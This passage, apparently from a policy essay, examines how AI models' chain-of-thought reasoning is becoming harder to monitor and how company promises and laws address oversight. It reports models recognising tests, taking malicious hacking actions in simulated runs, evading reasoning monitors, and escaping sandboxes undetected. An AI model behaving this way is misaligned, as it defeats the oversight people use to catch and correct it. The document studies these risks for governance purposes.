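But models can behave well because they recognize a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior it saw substantial evidence either way. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra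 often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, so AISI couldn't tell how it would act in a real network.

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations. Pachocki therefore considers the ability to check whether alignment methods worked "arguably even more important" than the methods themselves, and describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for doing so. This view is in tension with the company's justification. It implies that better alignment cannot fully make up for less readable reasoning, because readable reasoning is a large part of how OpenAI would know that the model is better aligned.

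The essay also gives a reason unrelated to sales for accepting less readable reasoning. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other dangerous AI, particularly in computer security. A developer who believes this will see delaying a model to keep its reasoning readable as a risk. Still, Pachocki calls racing forward at all costs absurd and does not think any laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share the same safety standards.

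### What made Astra harder to monitor

The disagreement over what caused the drop in monitorability is also a disagreement over how much performance developers must give up to keep reasoning readable. If recurrence was the cause, OpenAI could have avoided the drop by giving up recurrence, but if the cause was general improvement, the only way to avoid it might have been to build a worse model.

In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and fairly confident that it had not significantly trained on the reasoning directly. Astra's control had grown during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models, and had risen along with its ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI was still investigating why.

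This denial covered only control over the text, whereas the worry about recurrence is that the model has less need to write the text at all. Pachocki gave a broader explanation, which has three parts and does not mention recurrence. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, some of which OpenAI has to supervise, so training pressure can affect the reasoning. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pre-training also makes them smarter even when they write nothing.

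OpenAI returned to the question on November 10. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied unwritten reasoning and control over the text separately. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase control. Unwritten reasoning improves with some architectural changes and with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training:

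perplexity = exp(−average of the logarithm of the probability given to each correct token)

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If it improved to one in eight, its perplexity would fall to 8. Developers have spent years trying to lower this number because a model that predicts text better is usually more capable at other things.

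The November findings are consistent with the system card, since OpenAI had ruled out architecture only as a cause of greater control. But they partly support the critics, because a change in design can make a model less dependent on written reasoning. They also support Pachocki's point about pre-training. OpenAI warned that its two measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

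draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reaches a similar conclusion by collecting evidence that lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning, and argues that architecture can add to the effect. The post asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. Such figures would help to separate the two causes. A looped model that does much better without writing than its perplexity predicts probably owes the difference to its design or some other change besides pre-training.

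draganover makes this comparison for Astra and finds that, on one benchmark, it does far better without writing than the trend among earlier models predicts. That points to something besides pre-training, and recurrence is an obvious candidate. But the comparison can't separate the loop from other changes OpenAI made at the same time, so outsiders still can't tell how much readable reasoning the company could have kept by giving up the loop. If the loop did most of the damage, the price of avoiding it might be a model that is somewhat larger and more expensive to run. If pre-training did most of it, the price is much higher, since a developer would have to stop improving the part of training on which almost everything else depends. No company in a close race is likely to do that alone.

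### GPT-6.2 and the December report

The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. According to its system card, the new model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

AISI published a wider survey, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, on December 2. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's tests of unreleased models to track several properties that make models easier to monitor. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

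凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. The September estimates were 30.9 and 3.6 minutes, but either pair shows a very large jump. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

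In another test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

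This matters for Astra because monitoring actions is the natural fallback when a model's reasoning becomes less informative. In OpenAI's results, monitors with access to actions caught most sabotage, which made that fallback look fairly strong. AISI's results suggest that it may be weakening too, at least where a model can do what is forbidden in a simple way. The institute still considered monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

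### A precedent or a case of restraint

Some researchers objected to Astra's design regardless of its measured effect. Hashim reports that they regard any step that weakens chain-of-thought monitoring for the sake of performance as "crossing the Rubicon", because they want a norm that no company ever makes that trade. A flat rule is easy to state, and a developer that breaks it can't pretend otherwise. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth, by comparison, has no obvious advantage over a limit of three times, and a company that is falling behind will find reasons to raise it. Winter (2026) takes a similar position in *Suspicious Minds* on grounds of accountability, arguing that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI.

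The November study points to a weakness in this position. A rule against recurrence would forbid one route to unwritten reasoning but not the other, which is better pre-training. A developer could obey the rule and still release models that write down less of their reasoning each year. A rule about measured monitorability would cover both routes, but it would be harder to enforce because results depend on the test and on how hard the model is reasoning.

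Others may doubt that readable reasoning was worth giving up performance for. Korbak and colleagues had warned that it was fragile and imperfect. If it will disappear anyway as models improve, a company that protects it may gain only a few years. The company might do better to fund other checks, such as monitors that read a network's internal activity. But a few years could be valuable if the other checks aren't ready. OpenAI is working on several of them and admits to "real uncertainty" about whether they will be enough.

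OpenAI says it deliberately held back by keeping Astra's depth close to that of a 2023 model and continuing to avoid training on the chain of thought. It also had no plans to sell a version with written reasoning switched off, although such a version would presumably be fast and cheap. Pachocki also maintains that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users mainly to shield it from pressure in training, and secondarily to protect it from copying. If this account is accurate, these are real restraints, but it's hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up, because a deeper loop might have been difficult to train or too slow to sell.

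### What OpenAI was willing to pay

OpenAI did spend money on oversight. It had introduced internal monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, and it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, including by customers, while the chain of thought was becoming less informative. OpenAI said this came at "significant compute cost" but gave no figure.

Keeping Astra's reasoning readable would have required a different sacrifice from spending on monitors. OpenAI could have used a design that wrote more down, made Astra reason longer by default, or delayed the release until it understood the drop. Any of these might have made the product worse, slower or later. OpenAI instead released the more capable model and spent more on monitoring it. This suggests that OpenAI was fairly willing to spend computing power on oversight but much less willing to give up capability. Neither can be quantified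 exactly from this case, because nobody has published how Astra would have performed with a more readable design.

A monitor that catches less is also worth less to the company that runs it. In the invented game between two firms, oversight costs 4 and prevents incidents that would cost the firm 6. Suppose it now prevents only some of them:

value of oversight to the firm = share of incidents prevented × 6

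Even without a rival, if incidents would cause losses of 6, the firm gains from giving up 4 for oversight only if oversight prevents more than two-thirds of them. At 60%, oversight is worth 3.6, so the firm would do better to drop it. But stronger models can do more damage. If the losses would be 12, the firm should keep oversight as long as it prevents more than a third of the incidents. Whether developers will give up less for oversight therefore depends on whether the monitor's success rate or the harm it could prevent changes faster.

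So far OpenAI has behaved as though the harm were growing faster, since it spent more on monitoring as the monitoring got worse. But more spending on monitoring may not protect readable reasoning. A developer can move that spending to monitors that watch actions or internal activity, which gives it less reason to sacrifice performance for readable reasoning in the next model. If that model writes down even less of its reasoning, the case for protecting what it does write weakens further. According to draganover, both OpenAI and Anthropic are already discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

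OpenAI promised in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It didn't say where the limit was, so when it released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later, outsiders couldn't tell how much closer the new model had come to the limit.

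## Voluntary promises and what they have been worth

OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring degrade past a certain limit, but it hasn't stated the limit, so a rival can't rely on the promise much. A rival that wants to keep its own models' reasoning readable would need to know exactly what OpenAI will keep doing, how outsiders would find out if it stopped, and what it will do if another company stops first.

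Any promise to keep up expensive oversight faces the same three tests. If the company doesn't name the practice, it can decide later what it meant, as OpenAI could with the 20% of its computing power it promised the Superalignment team. If outsiders can't check the promise, the company can break it without anyone reacting. And if the company hasn't allowed for rivals, the promise gets more expensive to keep each time a rival drops the practice. "We will do this as long as our competitors do" is a weaker promise, but a company can better afford to keep it, and its competitors have a reason to go along. (In one version of the invented two-firm game, each firm keeps oversight only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will.)

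### What researchers at rival laboratories asked for

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, a group of 41 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, published a paper on readable reasoning. They asked developers to build good tests of monitorability, publish the results and the tests' limitations in system cards, and weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model.

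The group gave examples of how developers could weigh monitorability. A developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier saved version. A developer considering a design without readable reasoning might explain its decision in the system card. But a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in alignment. The researchers warned that a firm commitment to keep the chain of thought as it is could hinder better safety methods.

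Developers have since done more to measure and report on monitorability than to weigh it in their decisions. OpenAI built its 13 evaluations and reported Astra's drop in monitorability at length. Google DeepMind published a simple test that other developers can use, and Anthropic disclosed how often it had accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to graders. But the public first heard from an anonymous source that Astra might use recurrent depth, and no developer is publicly known to have gone back to an earlier version of a model because its reasoning was easier to read.

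The requests were fairly specific, and outsiders can see whether a company publishes test results. But the researchers spoke for themselves and not for their employers. No company promised anything, so OpenAI didn't break its word by releasing Astra, even though Pachocki had signed the paper. The group also didn't say what a developer should do if a rival gained an advantage by ignoring the requests.

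The companies came closer to a joint position through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. In a brief, the forum recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer designs that have to write down long reasoning, at least until researchers can get similar insight by examining a network's internal activity. For example, it says a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

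That example is easy because the developer gives up little to keep a lot. The Forum doesn't say what to do if a change would make the model much more capable but its reasoning somewhat harder to read, which is roughly the choice OpenAI faced with Astra. "All else equal" doesn't help either, because a developer is tempted by a less readable design only when something else is unequal, such as the model's speed or accuracy.

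### Promises to governments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, the White House persuaded 16 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect trained parameters from theft and report publicly on what the models can do. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

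The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple only four. The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. All 16 had reported what their models could do, which also helps to promote them. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

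A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. The researchers counted only public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. The commitments were also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments. But that vagueness is itself a flaw in the promises, and Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

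The next round of promises was more ambitious. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks explaining how they measure severe risks and which they would consider intolerable. According to the UK government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by a summit in France in early 2025.

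Four more companies later joined the original 16, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts only 12 published frameworks. In February 2025, The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks such promises, found that most of the original 16, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not done everything they promised (press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

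Each company sets its own threshold for when the promise not to deploy applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing steps as serious as a pause.

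Low scores are natural in such a young industry, but a company that adopted the best provision from each of its peers' frameworks would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more without inventing anything new. The study assessed what companies had written, and their practice may be better or worse.

Outside reviewers could check whether companies follow their frameworks, but first they have to decide what counts as following them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that grading the promises as written leaves a lot open to interpretation. A reviewer can instead turn each promise into specific controls. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing work after an alert would be easier to check than "we monitor our models appropriately," which could mean almost anything.

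Neither set of promises covers readable reasoning. The White House announced its commitments more than a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the companies that made promises in Seoul left themselves free to choose their own safeguards. A company could keep all of these promises and still release a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

### Clauses about rivals

The companies did not tell either government what they would do if a competitor broke its promises. Some addressed this in their own frameworks, usually by allowing themselves to be less careful too. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

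Such a clause stops a careful company from losing customers to a careless one, but it also lets standards fall without anyone breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to their competitors' models, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If every company may release a model that adds up to 10% to the risk from models already on the market, ten such releases could raise the total risk to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10).

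Anthropic's original policy had no escape of this kind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with promises that depend on its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three situations:

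| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until it at least matches those competitors on safety |
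| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for no more effort or money than the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. For AI research, Anthropic's working definition is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

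The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Oversight is under the most pressure in such a race, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in one. A single careless competitor releases it from the duty to match the others. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong, although it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

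The clause on better safeguards could help keep models' reasoning readable in one case. If OpenAI found a cheap way to make its models easier to monitor, and Anthropic could do the same for no more money, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to do so. Anthropic could decline if the method made Claude noticeably worse but had little effect on OpenAI's models.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

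Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in as models became more dangerous, but politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

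A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later levels. The research organization RAND had concluded that meeting a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could afford the safeguards it had already adopted, so its worry was about the cost of future ones.

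Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced this situation, so it gave up the promise before having to keep it.

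In its place, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outside experts review the reports on its most capable models. It also publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and grades itself on them. The reports have been useful, since the one from August 2026 disclosed further leaks of the chain of thought into training. Outsiders therefore know more about what Anthropic does, but its commitments are weaker. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

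In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. If Anthropic couldn't make such a commitment, they saw little reason for anyone else to try.

The criticism grew in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the organizers also cited the February decision, and the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures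 within a week. Some signers were safety researchers and others wanted AI to develop faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should have done.

None of this refutes Anthropic's argument about pausing alone. In the invented game, too, a firm that keeps oversight while its rival drops it ends up worst off. But the old promise was valuable to others only if Anthropic would keep it when doing so put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected that to happen. The public criticism is itself a penalty for withdrawing, and it came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It might discourage other companies from breaking their promises, but it might also discourage them from making any.

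In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. A short pause after an incident is easier than the open-ended one Anthropic had promised. Still, it shows that a leading developer can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, which complicates the argument that no company can stop alone.

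### Offers to slow down together

If pausing alone is too expensive, companies could agree to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies would accept slower progress if everyone slowed down. But the employees couldn't commit their employers to anything, and they asked for the means to slow down rather than a particular limit.

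Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require developers to assess risks, admit outside testers and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

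A developer that produces such a model every six months would lose a third to a half of each cycle to the wait. Because the law would apply to every leading developer in the country, none would fall behind another by waiting. The evaluators could use that time to read the new model's reasoning, but nothing in these measures would specifically require the developer to change a model that wrote little of its reasoning down. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

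OpenAI's proposal addresses monitoring more directly. In November, Pachocki suggested that companies agree to limit how capable their models become, using perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

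OpenAI has measured perplexity on its own unpublished code since GPT-3.5, keeping that code out of the training data. It reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Using the earlier formula:

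perplexity at a loss of 0.99 = exp(0.99) ≈ 2.7

perplexity at a loss of 0.76 = exp(0.76) ≈ 2.1

The model's typical probability for the correct next token therefore rose from about 37% to about 47%. A small change in this probability can mean a large change in what a model can do, so the exact level of a limit would matter a great deal.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with several objections. Each company measures perplexity on its own code, and some code is easier to predict, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic may not mean the same as 0.8 at OpenAI. Perplexity also doesn't measure what models learn after pre-training. He compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If companies agreed to limit only pre-training, Kaplan expects them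 to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

This objection is especially serious for readable reasoning. Lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning, so a limit on perplexity would slow one of the changes that make models harder to monitor. But OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. If perplexity were the only thing limited, models might still have to write down their hardest reasoning but get better at controlling what a monitor sees. The limit might also miss designs such as recurrent depth if they improved unwritten reasoning more than they lowered perplexity.

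OpenAI's proposal comes closest to protecting readable reasoning, because it would make further progress depend on monitoring. But a company might meet the requirement by monitoring actions or internal activity, and let the written reasoning deteriorate. Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Kaplan's reply suggests that evaluators working inside the laboratories could do the checking.

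None of these offers specifies how much accuracy, speed or money a developer should give up to keep a model's reasoning readable. A company could support all of them and still make the choice OpenAI made with Astra, unless it had already reached one of the limits.

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking American antitrust law. It restricts agreements between competitors that limit or worsen what they sell, because these usually hurt customers. A pact to delay better models, or to avoid a design that makes them cheaper, could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety.

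On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

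The lawsuit makes useful promises riskier, whatever its outcome. A company that promises to hold back a model for three months if its competitors do the same is making a conditional offer that a plaintiff could call a bargain, while a vague promise to be responsible is fairly safe from such a claim. Companies could probably defend an agreement to publish the same monitorability tests more easily than an agreement to avoid recurrent depth, since publishing results takes nothing away from customers.

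The government could reduce this risk without changing the law. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which safety agreements the government wouldn't challenge, although private customers might still sue. A law that required the same oversight of every developer would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

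### Whether staff can hold a company to its word

If a company breaks a promise that outsiders can't check, its staff may be the only people who know. They can object, resign or tell someone outside, but few companies do much to protect them. Stelling and colleagues gave 8 of the 12 companies 10% or less for encouraging staff to speak up. OpenAI scored 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but did not promise in its framework to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Anthropic scored 90%, and in its 2026 policy it still promises to protect staff who report violations and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

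On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had signed the 2025 paper on readable reasoning, and Korbak and Balesni were its lead authors, though none of them worked at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

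The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) describes both accounts. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

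Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to protect some information, including details that would help someone steal or misuse its models. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees more cautious, because an employee who wants to warn an evaluator now has to consider whether OpenAI will see the warning as a leak.

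More than a thousand people could sign *Pacing the Frontier* because a general request for a slowdown reveals nothing confidential. But showing that a company has broken a specific promise usually requires internal evidence, such as test results or records of which training runs it monitored. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the company still decides which of that evidence its staff may share.

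## Laws that would make every developer pay

A law can require every developer to keep its systems open to oversight, even if they perform worse, when no developer would risk promising this alone. It changes a company's decision because the company can no longer gain an advantage by dropping oversight while its rivals keep it.

In the invented game between two firms, a penalty of more than 8 made both keep oversight, but only because the government was certain to catch a firm that dropped it. If it might not, a firm will consider

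expected penalty = chance of being caught × penalty

If a firm that breaks the law has an even chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than 16. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than 80. Neither firm ever earns more than 54 from a generation of models, and a firm can't pay a penalty it doesn't have the money for. Where breaches are hard to detect, a government may therefore also need inspectors or the power to stop a release.

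What a law requires matters as much as the penalty for breaking it. If a model's reasoning has become harder to read, a disclosure law makes the company tell somebody, while a law requiring legibility would stop the company from releasing the model. Nearly all the law now in force requires only disclosure, which changes the company's decision only if the people who read the disclosure can act on it.

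### What Europe requires developers to report

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the risk that people lose control of a model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is optional, and companies may show compliance by other means (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

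A company that signs must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The report describes the model's architecture in general terms and explains how it differs from the company's other models. The company must also keep a detailed description of the architecture in case the AI Office asks for it.

The report must also cover any material change in the risks. The code's examples include a new architecture that makes models much more capable or efficient, and a change that affects how well safeguards work, such as when "the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". GPT-6 Astra clearly fits the second example and, if it uses recurrent depth, may fit the first. As Constantin points out, the code therefore makes what Korbak and colleagues asked of developers part of a filing with a regulator.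 The AI Office may already know what outsiders are still guessing about Astra's design. The public may never learn it, because companies publish only a summary with commercial secrets removed, and only where publishing it helps to manage the risk.

The code doesn't define "less legible", and researchers have no agreed measure. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI each use their own tests. A single test can also give different results for chains of different lengths, as OpenAI's tests of Astra did. One company could accurately report the average drop, and another could accurately report the drop at equal length.

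The code comes closest to requiring legibility in its rule on whether to proceed. A company may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for safeguards failing. If the company's safety case depends on reading the chain of thought and the chain becomes unreadable, the company must find another safeguard or hold the model back. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code lists methods for making chains of thought transparent only as an example of an "emerging" safeguard. A developer can follow the code and still release a less readable model, as long as it reports the change and can argue that the risks are acceptable.

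One provision requires a company to give enough independent evaluators free access to a new model's chains of thought, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process. OpenAI and Anthropic hide the raw chains of thought from customers, so this would open them to people outside the companies.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and require a company to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, which is large enough to matter even if the company is fairly unlikely to be caught.

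The AI Office has begun enforcement by requesting information from providers. It sent the first requests on August 24, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which should make it more likely to detect a breach that only staff know about.

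Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that the companies partly set for themselves. Companies decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and the law doesn't require them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices. A company would have to reveal which ones it had made, but could still make them as it liked. For readable reasoning, a company might have to state how large a drop in monitorability it would accept, which OpenAI has not done.

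A company may also be able to avoid the rules by keeping a model to itself, because the EU AI Act's duties mainly apply to models that a company puts on the market. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations, and it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI told METR it did not intend for production. OpenAI has nevertheless cooperated to some extent. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes a filing that the Act may not have required, but a regulator can't count on every company to cooperate in this way.

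### California and New York hold companies to their own rules

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to FPF's guide to the law, *California's SB 53*, developers must also publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. The largest developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the law covers some activity that never leads to a product.

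None of this requires a company to keep a model's reasoning readable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California Assembly described its successor, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), as "very light-touch". SB 53 says that lawmakers want more transparency but that safety will also depend on developers taking due care.

A dispute over Astra shows how the law works. In May, OpenAI published a framework under which it would rate each new model from one to three on four risks, including loss of control. The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of then releasing three models, including Astra, without publishing any of these ratings. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI is "confident" it complied. OpenAI did assess Astra under an older framework, but the Midas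 Project says that framework has no category for loss of control.

The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. If OpenAI's California framework set a numerical limit on how far monitoring may degrade, the state could penalize the company for crossing it. A promise not to go "beyond a limit", without giving a number, is much harder to break.

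The penalties are small, too. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, which is less than experts' lowest estimate of the cost of computing power used in the Hugging Face investigation ($4 million). A company that expects to earn more than the penalty by releasing a model a few days sooner has little financial reason to obey, though it may still care about its reputation or provoking a tougher law.

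New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers will have to publish frameworks for managing risk and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, and the final version is closer to California's law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

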